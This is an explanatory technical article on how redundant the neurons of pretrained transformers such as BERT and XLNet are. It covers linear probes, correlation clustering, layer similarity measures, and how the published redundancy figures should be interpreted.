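# Redundancy and focused or distributed encoding in the neurons of pretrained transformers

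## What is a neuron in a transformer, and what makes one redundant?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. A pretrained transformer is one that developers have trained on a large body of general text, before any adaptation to a particular task. Researchers call the individual numbers inside such a network neurons, by loose analogy with the brain. The value a neuron takes on a given token is its activation.

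Between 2018 and 2021, several groups studied how many of these neurons a simple classifier needs to recover information such as the grammar of a sentence, and found that it often needs few. They also studied whether a property such as "this word is a verb" has a focused encoding, where a few neurons are enough to predict it, or a distributed encoding, where many are needed. Researchers who study transformer circuits, the mechanisms by which a network computes its outputs, have their own findings about neurons, but they use the word for a different part of the network.

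Most of the early experiments used two models, BERT and XLNet. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT, a transformer, on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. It learned to fill in hidden words and to tell whether one passage followed another. BERT uses the context on both sides of a word, and its base version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2019) trained XLNet to predict the words of a text one after another, in randomly drawn orders, instead of filling in hidden words. Over many orders, XLNet also learns to use context from both sides. Its base version has the same number of layers as BERT-base, and they are the same width.

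### One layer, step by step

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding, which has 768 numbers in BERT-base. Every layer then adds to that vector twice, once through attention and once through a small feed-forward network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron).

Attention brings in information from other tokens. For each token, it computes a weight for every token in the text and outputs a weighted sum of vectors derived from those tokens. In "The keys to the cabinet are", attention could carry the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "are". Each layer of BERT-base runs 12 of these operations, called heads, in parallel.

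The MLP, by contrast, works on one token's vector at a time. Vaswani and colleagues define it as

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

In BERT-base, the matrix $W_1$ expands the 768 numbers of $x$ to 3,072, which form the hidden layer. A nonlinearity then acts on each of these numbers separately; in the original transformer, it sets the negative ones to zero. $W_2$ then brings the result back down to 768 numbers. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) relies on an equivalent view of this last step, in which each hidden unit multiplies one fixed vector by its own activation. The MLP's output is the sum of these 3,072 scaled vectors, so a unit whose activation is zero contributes nothing.

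Neither attention nor the MLP replaces the token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream, and treat it as the channel through which all layers communicate. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write it as

$$r^{(i)} = r^{(i-1)} + a^{(i)} + m^{(i)}$$

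where $r^{(0)}$ is the embedding, $a^{(i)}$ the attention output of layer $i$ and $m^{(i)}$ its MLP output. After layer 5 the stream holds the embedding, five attention outputs and five MLP outputs, all added together.

This description is slightly too simple for BERT, which follows the design of Vaswani and colleagues almost exactly. That design normalises the vector after every addition, so earlier contributions remain in the total, but each later normalisation rescales them.

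### Two things called a neuron

Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, treat each number in a layer's output vector as a neuron. They count the embedding as a layer, so BERT-base has 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons. Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, count neurons the same way and explain in a footnote that "neuron" means one dimension of a representation, even when a whole transformer block produced it.

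In circuits research, a neuron is a hidden unit of the MLP. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition and reads the unit's value after the nonlinearity. BERT-base has 12 layers with 3,072 of these units each, and its embedding layer has no MLP, so the total is 36,864 neurons.

The names "output dimension" and "MLP neuron" keep the two apart.

| | Output dimension | MLP neuron |
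|---|---|---|
| What it is | One coordinate of a layer's output vector | One hidden unit inside a layer's MLP |
| Number in BERT-base | 9,984 | 36,864 |
| Who calls it a neuron | Dalvi and colleagues; Durrani and colleagues | Elhage and colleagues; Arora and colleagues; Tigges and colleagues; Shone and Dunlap |

Circuits research has also been somewhat inconsistent about what it calls a neuron. Arora and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons in this field took the MLP's output, $m^{(i)}$, as the "neurons", which is neither the hidden layer nor the full output of the transformer layer.

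An output dimension sums the contributions of the embedding and every attention and MLP block up to that point, and all 3,072 MLP neurons in a layer can add to the same dimension. Each MLP neuron, by contrast, has its own nonlinearity. This makes its axis part of what circuits researchers call a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages the features a model represents to align with that axis.

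Output dimensions are also tied to one another across layers. Dimension 100 after layer 6 is the rescaled sum of dimension 100 after layer 5 and whatever layer 6 added. The 9,984 neurons are therefore 768 coordinates read at 13 depths, and some overlap between the readings follows from the architecture alone. MLP neurons with the same index in different layers are not tied in this way.

### The linear probe

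To find out what the activations contain, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them. They run labelled text through the pretrained model, record the activations for each word, and train the classifier on them. The model's weights stay fixed. If the model splits a word into several tokens, Dalvi and colleagues use the activations of the last token.

The probe in these studies is linear: for each possible label it multiplies every activation by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the sums into probabilities. Durrani and colleagues choose the weights $\theta$ that minimise

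$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_i \log P_\theta(t_{w_i} \mid w_i) + \lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$$

The first term is small when the probe gives high probability to the correct label $t_{w_i}$ of each word $w_i$. The $\lambda_1$ term pushes weights to zero, which favours solutions with few neurons, while the $\lambda_2$ term favours spreading the weight over neurons that carry similar information. The size of a weight is later used to measure a neuron's importance, so the balance between the $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ terms partly determines how focused a property looks. Durrani and colleagues set this balance by an automated search.

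These studies compare smaller sets of neurons with an "oracle", a probe trained on all 9,984 output dimensions. With 44 labels, the oracle has about 440,000 weights, and with the 1,272 labels of the largest task it has about 12.7 million, fitted to only 150,000 training words. A classifier that large can memorise its training data, so the name "oracle" somewhat overstates how good it is.

Durrani and colleagues checked for this with a control task from Hewitt and Liang (2019). They assigned each distinct word a fixed, arbitrary label and trained the probe to predict those labels instead. Using all of BERT's neurons, the probe reached 92.2% accuracy on the largest real task, only 7.3 points above its accuracy of about 85% on the arbitrary labels. A high score from a probe that uses all neurons is therefore weak evidence on its own about what kind of linguistic knowledge the activations hold.

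### The language tasks

Four of the tasks attach a label to every word. The label counts below are those of Dalvi and colleagues.

| Task | Labels | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging (POS) | 44 | In "She reads every book", "reads" is a present-tense verb in the third person singular (VBZ) |
| Semantic tagging (SEM) | 73 | "No" in "no book" gets a tag for negation (NOT) |
| Chunking | 22 | In "She reads every book", "every" begins a noun phrase (B-NP) and "book" continues it (I-NP) |
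| CCG supertagging | 1,272 | In "She reads every book", "reads" is (S\NP)/NP |

*Towards Universal Semantic Tagging* (Abzianidze and Bos, 2017) proposes semantic tags because part-of-speech tags leave out much of what a word means. For example, a part-of-speech tagger labels both "every" and "no" as determiners, though they have opposite meanings. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2000 Shared Task* (Tjong Kim Sang and Buchholz, 2000) defines chunking as dividing a text into non-overlapping groups of syntactically related words.

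Combinatory Categorial Grammar (CCG) is a theory in which each word's label, or supertag, specifies what the word combines with. A forward slash means that the word combines with something on its right, and a backslash means something on its left. The label (S\NP)/NP therefore describes a word that needs a noun phrase to its right ("every book") and then another to its left ("she") to make a sentence, S. *Exploring the Syntactic Abilities of RNNs with Multi-task Learning* (2017) illustrates this with the verbs "smile", "build" and "seem", which have different supertags because they combine with different things.

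Prepositions are harder to label because, as *Something Old, Something New* (2021) explains, the right label for a word like "in" depends on whether its phrase modifies a noun or a verb. In "She reads books in bed", the phrase "in bed" describes the reading, while in "She reads books in Welsh", "in Welsh" more naturally describes the books. A tagger that makes this distinction correctly has already worked out most of the sentence's grammatical structure.

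The other tasks come from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests from 2018, and attach one label or score to a whole sentence or pair of sentences. Dalvi and colleagues used seven of them:

- SST-2 asks for the sentiment of a sentence from a film review. "A dull, predictable film" is negative.
- MRPC and QQP ask whether two sentences, or two questions, mean the same.
- MNLI and RTE ask whether one sentence follows from another. "A woman is outdoors" follows from "A woman is cycling through a park".
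- QNLI asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.
- STS-B asks for a score of how similar two sentences are.

The procedure is different for the sentence tasks. The probe's input is the vector of a special marker that BERT has at the start of every text. Devlin and colleagues warn that this vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence until the model is fine-tuned, which means training all its weights further on the task, so Dalvi and colleagues fine-tuned both models before probing them on GLUE. Their sentence-level results therefore describe a network already trained on the task, whereas their word-level results describe one that was only pretrained. A small neuron count on sentiment may be due in large part to that extra training.

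### Duplicate, irrelevant or recoverable

Dalvi and colleagues define redundancy broadly: "two neurons are considered to be redundant if they serve the same purpose", where the purpose is to provide useful input to a classifier for some task. They explicitly include neurons that are merely irrelevant to the task. A neuron can be dispensable in three different ways.

A neuron may be redundant because it duplicates another. If neuron B always equals twice neuron A, a linear probe can do without B by adding twice B's weight to A's weight. B is also redundant if it always equals the negative of A. Such pairs can be detected from the correlation between their activations, without reference to any task, and Dalvi and colleagues call this general redundancy.

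A neuron may instead be irrelevant to a particular task. A neuron that tracks whether a text is about football could be unlike any other in the network and still be of no use for part-of-speech tagging, though it might be indispensable for another task.

A neuron can also be redundant because its information is recoverable from several other neurons together, even if none of them duplicates it. Suppose neuron D is always the sum of A and C, which are independent and have equal variance. A probe that has A and C gains no information from D. Yet D's correlation with each is only $1/\sqrt{2}$, about 0.71, and if D were the sum of 100 such neurons, its correlation with each would be 0.1. A test that compares neurons only in pairs would therefore fail to detect that D is redundant.

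Dalvi and colleagues' other measure, task-specific redundancy, is the share of neurons that a probe for one task can do without. It does not distinguish between the three cases. If a tagger needs 3% of the neurons, the other 97% could repeat those few, encode unrelated information, or hold the same information spread across many neurons.

A result from Durrani and colleagues bears on the scattered case. They trained a probe on all of BERT's output dimensions, then set all but a fifth of the activations to zero without retraining. On CCG supertagging, keeping the fifth they had ranked highest gave 75.1% accuracy, and keeping a random fifth gave 71.1%. For part-of-speech tagging, the figures were 90.2% and 28.5%. They conclude that information about a complex task is distributed across the network, which causes redundancy. That is plausible, but the lowest-ranked fifth still reached 59.1% on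 CCG, so some of the random set's score may come from easy, frequent words rather than from syntax stored in many places.

In all these senses, a neuron is redundant for a probe. The network may still depend on it, because later layers take input from the whole residual stream, not just the neurons the probe selected.

### Room to spare, or too little room?

The redundancy results suggest that a transformer has spare capacity. Dalvi and colleagues report that, on average across their tasks, 85% of BERT-base's output dimensions can be removed without any loss of accuracy.

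Circuits research arrived at nearly the opposite picture. Elhage and colleagues expect space in the residual stream to be "in very high demand", because a single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and every layer adds its output to the same stream. In BERT-base, 36,864 MLP neurons share 768 coordinates, or 48 neurons per coordinate, even before counting attention. This shortage motivates the idea of superposition, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* summarized the usual account as a story about what happens when a network "runs out of neurons", and argued that it is mistaken.

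The two definitions of a neuron do not by themselves resolve the conflict, because the coordinates that Dalvi and colleagues found to be mostly dispensable are those of the residual stream, which is supposed to be overcrowded.

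## How many neurons repeat what other neurons carry?

Dalvi and colleagues used correlation clustering to measure general redundancy, the overlap between neurons regardless of task. They grouped output dimensions whose activations rise and fall together, kept one neuron from each group, and tested whether a probe trained on the neurons they kept matched the oracle. The 85% figure for BERT comes from this test, and it depends heavily on how similar neurons must be to share a group.

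### Correlation clustering, step by step

The method starts from recorded activations. For part-of-speech tagging, about 44,000 words pass through the model, so each of the 9,984 neurons becomes a list of about 44,000 numbers. For every pair of neurons $x$ and $y$, one then computes the Pearson correlation

$$r_{xy} = \frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}}$$

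where $x_t$ is the activation of $x$ on word $t$ and $\bar x$ is its average. The correlation is 1 if the two neurons always rise together in exact proportion, −1 if one falls as the other rises, and near 0 if they have no linear relation. With 9,984 neurons there are almost 50 million pairs.

Each correlation becomes a distance, $d = 1 - |r|$. The absolute value treats exact opposites as duplicates.

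Agglomerative clustering starts with each neuron in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. Under average linkage, the distance between two clusters is the average of $d$ over all pairs with one neuron from each. Merging stops when the closest clusters are further apart than a chosen threshold. The procedure then keeps one random neuron from each cluster and trains a new probe on only these neurons, which is the only step that uses labels.

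Suppose there are four neurons with these correlations:

| | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | −0.85 | 0.40 |
| B | | −0.65 | 0.50 |
| C | | | −0.30 |

A and B are closest, at a distance of 0.10, and merge first. C is 0.15 from A and 0.35 from B, an average of 0.25, so it joins them next. D's distances from the other three are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.70, an average of 0.60. A threshold of 0.3 stops the merging before D joins and leaves two neurons, while a threshold of 0.7 puts all four in one cluster and leaves one.

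At the 0.3 threshold, B and C share a cluster although they are 0.35 apart. This is possible because the code in NeuroX, Dalvi and colleagues' published library for analysing neurons, uses average linkage, which limits only the average distance, although they describe the threshold as the maximum distance between any two members. The effect is larger at 0.7, where the random pick might keep C and drop D, even though their correlation is −0.30. The square of a correlation gives the share of variance that two neurons have in common, here 9%, so a linear probe would lose the other 91% of D's variance.

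### 85% at a loose threshold

The table below shows how many of BERT's neurons remain after clustering at different thresholds. The counts differ between tasks, evidently because the clustering used each task's own activations. The columns for word and sentence tasks average the per-task results of Dalvi and colleagues.

| Threshold | Lowest average correlation at which clusters merge | Kept, four word tasks | Kept, seven sentence tasks | Kept, all eleven | Average accuracy |
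|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clustering | | 9,984 | 9,984 | 9,984 | 88.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 6,811 | 8,793 | 8,072 | 88.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 2,566 | 6,289 | 4,935 | 88.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1,211 | 3,708 | 2,800 | 88.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 792 | 1,885 | 1,488 | 88.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 758 | 1,217 | 1,050 | 86.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 402 | 805 | 659 | 72.5% |

At 0.7, BERT keeps 1,488 of its 9,984 neurons, a reduction of 85%, and average accuracy changes by only 0.1 points. Accuracy rises by about 0.8 points on the word tasks, from 93.0% to 93.8%, and falls by about 0.6 on the sentence tasks, so the two changes nearly cancel out in the average. Both changes are small, and so are some of the test sets. On RTE, the drop from 70.0% to 69.0% amounts to about three of 277 sentence pairs.

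The meaning of the 85% figure is less clear. A threshold of 0.7 lets clusters merge at an average correlation of only 0.3, and two neurons correlated at 0.3 share about 9% of their variance. Such a correlation over 44,000 words is very unlikely to be chance, but it is too weak to make the neurons copies of each other. Accuracy can still hold up after such merging, because the discarded information may be recoverable from several remaining neurons together or may be irrelevant to all eleven tasks. The clustering uses no labels, but its effect is measured by accuracy on labelled tasks, so a figure meant to measure general redundancy includes some task-specific redundancy. Random subsets of neurons also do fairly well on some tasks, which weakens the evidence that the clustering chooses neurons well.

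At a threshold of 0.3, clusters merge only if their average correlation is at least 0.7, meaning they share about half their variance. BERT then keeps 4,935 neurons on average without losing accuracy, so 51% are redundant. Dalvi and colleagues chose this threshold for a practical neuron-selection tool after seeing that neurons in a cluster behaved similarly but not identically. If the required average correlation is 0.9, which is close to duplication, 19% of neurons are redundant over all tasks and 32% on the word tasks.

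All of these figures could also be too low, because comparing neurons in pairs misses those whose activity can be predicted only from many others together.

### XLNet is not more redundant than BERT

The corresponding headline figure for XLNet is 92%, which makes it look considerably more redundant than BERT. This difference is an artefact of averaging. In the detailed results of Dalvi and colleagues, the average number of neurons that XLNet keeps at 0.7 is 830. That is the average of the four word tasks alone (833, 833, 830 and 824), while BERT's 1,488 is an average over all eleven. XLNet keeps between 1,627 and 2,348 neurons on the seven sentence tasks. Including them gives

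$$\frac{3{,}320 + 13{,}339}{11} \approx 1{,}514$$

where 3,320 is the total for the word tasks and 13,339 the total for the sentence tasks. So XLNet also loses 85% of its neurons. The accuracy printed beside the 830, 88.5%, does cover all eleven tasks, which makes the slip easy to miss.

BERT is, if anything, slightly more redundant than XLNet when the two are compared on the same tasks and at the same threshold. On the word tasks at a threshold of 0.7, the clustering removes 92% of the neurons in both models. Over all tasks at 0.3, it removes 51% of BERT's neurons and 48% of XLNet's.

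The gap between word and sentence tasks is much larger than the gap between the models, and part of it probably comes from how the clustering treats neurons that never vary. On the sentence tasks, the probe reads only the vector of a special marker. At the embedding layer, this vector is the same for every text because the marker and its position never change in BERT. As expected, a probe on that layer alone scores 50.9% on two-way sentiment classification and 0.0% on STS-B. The correlation between a constant neuron and any other neuron is undefined, and NeuroX replaces it with zero. This puts the constant neuron at the maximum distance from all others and leaves it in a cluster of its own.

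If the original experiments treated these neurons the same way, clustering keeps 768 constant neurons on every sentence task at every threshold shown above. This would explain why the counts never fall below 768. It would also explain why BERT scores only 56.5% on sentiment at 0.9 despite keeping 778 neurons, since all but ten of them would be constants. Excluding the constants raises the share of BERT's neurons that clustering removes on the sentence tasks at 0.7 from 81% to 88%.

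### The probe with every neuron is a weak reference

Accuracy rose on the word tasks even though the smaller probe received strictly less information than the oracle. Dalvi and colleagues also trained a probe on each layer separately, and the results suggest why.

| | POS | SEM | CCG | Chunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, all 9,984 neurons | 95.2% | 92.0% | 90.1% | 94.6% |
| BERT, best single layer (768) | 96.3% | 93.4% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
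| BERT, after clustering at 0.7 (about 792) | 96.2% | 93.2% | 91.6% | 94.1% |
| XLNet, all 9,984 neurons | 95.9% | 92.5% | 90.8% | 94.2% |
| XLNet, best single layer (768) | 96.8% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 94.2% |
| XLNet, after clustering at 0.7 (about 830) | 96.6% | 93.0% | 91.9% | 93.2% |

A probe on BERT's sixth layer alone reaches 96.3% accuracy on part-of-speech tagging, over a percentage point more than the oracle, which is a probe on all the layers together. The oracle could have matched that score by setting its weights on the other layers to zero, so its lower score comes from how it was fitted and not from a lack of information. It has 13 times as many weights to fit as a probe on one layer, so it can overfit more easily.

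Matching the oracle is therefore fairly easy. Dalvi and colleagues count a layer as sufficient for a task if a probe on it reaches 99% of the oracle's accuracy. On CCG supertagging, nine of BERT's twelve layers pass, from the fourth to the twelfth. If the reference were the best single layer instead, only five would pass, from the sixth to the tenth. The same applies to the clustering results, where "no loss" means no loss relative to a probe that was already less accurate than it could have been.

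The oracle's accuracy also varies somewhat between experiments. On part-of-speech tagging in BERT, it is 95.7% in the clustering experiment and 95.2% in the single-layer experiment, though the probe is nominally the same. A half-point difference between probes is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

For sentence tasks, the information the probe needs is concentrated near the top of the network, whereas for word tasks most layers are good enough on their own. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the last layer of the fine-tuned BERT scores 82.0%, compared with 81.7% for the oracle, but the sixth layer scores only 71.6%. On RTE, the best single layer scores 66.4%, below the oracle's 69.3%.

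### One coordinate at thirteen depths

On the word tasks, the number of BERT neurons that remain after clustering falls quickly from 2,566 at a threshold of 0.3 to 1,211 at 0.5. It then levels off close to the width of one layer, which is 768, with 792 neurons at 0.7 and 758 at 0.8. XLNet levels off a little later, with about 830 and 771 neurons at those two thresholds. The count drops again only at 0.9, to roughly 400 in both models.

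A plausible explanation is that most of the clusters each consist of one coordinate of the residual stream, read at different depths. Dalvi and colleagues do not draw this inference, but it fits the architecture, in which each layer only adds an update to what it receives. For example, *What do you mean, BERT?* (2019) finds that the vector BERT adds to mark a token as belonging to the first or second passage leaves a constant shift in the output of every later layer.

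How strongly copying ties two readings together depends on the size of the update. Let a coordinate enter a layer with variance 1, and let the layer add an independent update with variance $v$. The covariance between input and output is 1 and the variance of the output is $1+v$, so their correlation is

$$r = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v}}$$

Normalisation changes this only a little. It multiplies each coordinate by a fixed gain, which has no effect on a correlation, and divides the whole vector by its spread, which varies somewhat from token to token.

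The correlation between neighbouring layers is 0.88 when $v = 0.3$. Even when $v = 1$, meaning the update is as large as everything before it, the correlation is 0.71, which is just enough to merge two neurons at the strict threshold of 0.3. The correlation across $k$ layers with the same relative update is $(1+v)^{-k/2}$. For $v = 0.3$, this is 0.59 after four layers and 0.21 after twelve.

These numbers allow a rough prediction of the clustering, assuming that $v$ is 0.3 in every layer and that different coordinates are unrelated. At a threshold of 0.3, average linkage can join at most five consecutive readings, so each coordinate's thirteen readings split into three or four clusters. That makes 2,304 to 3,072 clusters in all, and BERT has 2,566. At 0.7, all thirteen readings join, which makes 768 clusters, and BERT has 792. Because $v$ was a free parameter and real updates surely differ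 between layers and coordinates, this agreement shows only that copying is enough to produce such counts.

*Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) provides some independent evidence on the size of the updates. It splits the output of each attention block into a part that comes from other tokens and a part that preserves the token's own vector, then compares their lengths. In BERT-base, the part from other tokens accounts for 18.8% of the total on average, although attention weights alone would suggest 97%. This makes it about 0.23 times as long as the preserved part. Variance scales with the square of length, so $v$ would be roughly 0.05 for an attention block. The MLP adds its own update, which the paper does not measure, and the share for individual tokens ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. A value of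 0.3 for a whole layer is therefore possible but unconfirmed.

Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) tested this more directly in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*. For each neuron in one layer, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in another layer, then averaged those correlations. Different layers of the same model had similar individual neurons, but neurons differed greatly between models, even where whole layers represented words in similar ways. One would expect this if the layers of a model share a set of coordinates through the residual stream, and nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates.

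In *BERT's output layer recognizes all hidden layers?*, Kao, Wu and colleagues (2020) fed BERT's output layer the vectors of earlier layers, which it had never received in training. In most of the models they tried, it still recovered over 80% of the input tokens from nearly every layer, so those layers must use broadly compatible coordinates. Kao and colleagues warn that residual connections cannot fully explain this, because BERT-large has the same connections and did much worse, especially in its early layers.

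The weights provide evidence that a few coordinates can keep a special role across depth. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) finds that dimensions of BERT-base with unusually large normalisation weights occur at the same index throughout the network. *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the attention weights, but only 11 of BERT-base's 768 coordinates stand out in three or more layers. These results provide little evidence about the other 757 coordinates.

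Dalvi and colleagues found that about 95% of clusters fall within one layer or adjacent layers at a threshold of 0.3. This is consistent with copying, since correlation fades with distance. But the figure comes from the sentence tasks, where 9,984 neurons form 6,289 clusters on average. At least 2,594 of those clusters must contain a single neuron, and so lie within one layer by definition. If the 95% includes them, it is much weaker evidence about where the neurons in larger clusters lie.

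The word-level counts suggest that neurons are more redundant across layers than within a layer. If neurons within a layer were the main duplicates, clustering would reduce the count well below 768 before it merged readings from different layers. Instead, the count stays near 768 even when an average correlation of 0.2 is enough to merge. Dalvi and colleagues concluded the opposite in an early version of their paper, and recommended making layers narrower instead of removing some.

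This would be easy to check, because NeuroX can print the neuron numbers in every cluster. If the numbering continues from one layer to the next, two neurons belong to the same coordinate when their numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 768.

If copying is the right explanation, most of the general redundancy on the word tasks would come from counting the same 768 coordinates thirteen times, so it would not be evidence of spare room in the residual stream. Keeping one reading of each coordinate would remove 92.3% of the 9,984 neurons, almost exactly what the clustering removes at 0.7, and leave a set about as wide and as accurate as one good layer. That set has some redundancy of its own. At 0.9 the clustering merges coordinates that are almost uncorrelated, and the 402 neurons that remain still score 92.1% on the word tasks, against 93.0% for the oracle. Those tasks evidently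 do not need every coordinate, though the discarded ones may carry other information.

### Do similar layers repeat the same work?

Whole layers overlap as well. Dalvi and colleagues compared them with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers, with one row per word and one column per neuron, and subtract its average from each column. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^{T}Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^{T}X\rVert\,\lVert Y^{T}Y\rVert}$$

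where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA is 1 if one layer is a rotated or rescaled version of the other, and 0 if the two have no linear relation. Because rotation makes no difference, it can be high even if no neuron in one layer resembles any single neuron in the other.

Using the same measure on BERT and XLNet, Wu and colleagues found that adjacent layers are the most similar. Copying would also produce this pattern. In the simple case above, with unrelated coordinates of equal variance, CKA between neighbouring layers would be $1/(1+v)$, or 0.77 for $v = 0.3$. Wu and colleagues also found high similarity between the layers of randomly initialised models, and suggest that these models merely pass information from bottom to top. Some of the similarity in trained models may therefore come from the architecture.

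Some experiments seem to support the idea that similar layers do the same job and that one of them could be removed. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) reports that BERT-Large and the later, larger Llama2-7B lose performance only gradually on many benchmarks as more of their middle layers are skipped without retraining. Kao and colleagues instead duplicated some of BERT's layers before fine-tuning, which did no harm and sometimes improved results slightly.

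But two layers can have similar outputs because both carry the same old content, while each adds something different to it. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured how much one layer's contribution depends on another's. If $g_i(h)$ is the update that layer $i$ computes from the vector $h$, the effect of layer $i$ on a later layer $j$ is

$$\delta_{ij}(h) = g_j(h + g_i(h)) - g_j(h)$$

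$\delta_{ij}$ is zero if layer $j$ would have written the same update without layer $i$. In seven trained language models with 16 to 32 layers, $\delta_{ij}$ for adjacent layers was between 0.52 and 0.80 times as large as layer $j$'s actual update. At the start of training, or in the earliest version available, the range was 0.30 to 0.43, so training made neighbouring layers depend on each other more. Pairs with high CKA tended to have a smaller $\delta_{ij}$, but the correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.19 to −0.66, which is too weak for either measure to substitute for the other.

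Kim and Lim then removed blocks of two, three or four consecutive layers and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In the five Pythia models, CKA was a useful guide to which layers could be removed. Removing the three most similar layers from Pythia-6.9B raised perplexity from 19.3 to 34.7, while removing the three least similar raised it to 4,859. CKA was not a useful guide in Amber-7B, where removing the two most similar layers raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, but removing the two least similar raised it only to 26.9.

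The same distinction applies to later methods for finding features in the residual stream. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) trains one sparse autoencoder on all layers at once. This network represents each activation vector using a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Across ten million tokens, most entries were active at several layers, but within a single prompt, most of an entry's activations occurred at just one layer. The active entries changed from layer to layer even though the vectors stayed relatively similar.

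A crosscoder is a related network that learns one dictionary for several layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), researchers use crosscoders partly to remove duplicates of features that persist across layers. *fmxcoders* (2026) finds that standard crosscoders mostly fail to capture such features, because each dictionary entry effectively depends on only one or two layers. A modified design produced 3 to 13 times as many coherent entries across four models.

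## How few neurons does one language task need?

To measure task-specific redundancy, researchers pick one task, rank the neurons by how heavily a probe relies on them, and count how many top-ranked neurons a new probe needs to come close to the oracle. For BERT, the new probe needs a few hundred of the 9,984 output dimensions on most word tasks, and only 10 on one of the sentence tasks. The counts depend a good deal on how close to the oracle the new probe must come, and the very small ones are probably due in large part to fine-tuning.

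### Linguistic Correlation Analysis

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ranking method under the name Linguistic Correlation Analysis and applied it to recurrent networks, an older design that reads a text one word at a time. The later work on BERT and XLNet uses nearly the same procedure.

It begins with the linear probe. For a word $w_i$ with activations $z_i$, the probe gives label $l$ the probability

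$$P_\theta(l \mid w_i) = \frac{\exp(\theta_l \cdot z_i)}{\sum_{l'} \exp(\theta_{l'} \cdot z_i)}$$

where $\theta_l$ holds one weight per neuron. Training fits these weights to the labels while keeping them small, through the penalties $\lambda_1 \lVert\theta\rVert_1$ (L1) and $\lambda_2 \lVert\theta\rVert_2^2$ (L2). Statisticians call this pair an elastic net. The L1 term adds up the absolute weights, and the L2 term adds up their squares.

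Suppose two neurons are exact duplicates and their probe weights must sum to 2. The L1 term is 2 however the weight is divided between them. The L2 term is 4 if one neuron takes all the weight but 2 if each takes half, so minimising it spreads the weight across both. If one neuron is slightly more informative than the other, L1 alone tends to drop the weaker one. L1 therefore tends to select fewer neurons, while L2 keeps groups of correlated neurons together.

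The ranking comes from the trained weights. For each label, the algorithm sorts the neurons by absolute weight and takes them from the top until they hold a given share of that label's total. It pools the neurons from all labels, raises the share, and appends whichever neurons are new. Take a probe with three labels and five neurons:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun | 4 | 3 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
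| Verb | −1 | 3 | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| Interjection | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

The absolute weights in each row add up to 10. At a share of 40%, "noun" adds A, "verb" adds D and "interjection" adds E. At 70%, "noun" and "verb" both add B, and at 90% "noun" adds C. The ranking is A, D and E, then B, then C. B comes fourth, although its total weight over all labels (7) is higher than A's (5) or D's (6), because the method favours neurons that matter most to a particular label. With the 1,272 labels of CCG supertagging, a single step can add hundreds of neurons, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to order neurons added in the same step.

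The penalty strengths $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ also shape the ranking. In 2018, Dalvi and colleagues chose them by hand, after finding that too much L1 ruins the probe: on English part-of-speech tagging, raising $\lambda_1$ from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-2}$ cut accuracy from 93.4% to 47.7%. Durrani and colleagues automated the choice by maximising a score, which with their settings comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(A_{\text{top}} - A_{\text{bottom}}) - (A_{\text{free}} - A_{\text{penalised}})\right]$$

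Here $A_{\text{top}}$ is the probe's accuracy with only the top fifth of the neurons, and $A_{\text{bottom}}$ is its accuracy with only the bottom fifth. $A_{\text{free}}$ is its accuracy with all neurons and no penalties, and $A_{\text{penalised}}$ is its accuracy with all neurons and the penalties being tested.

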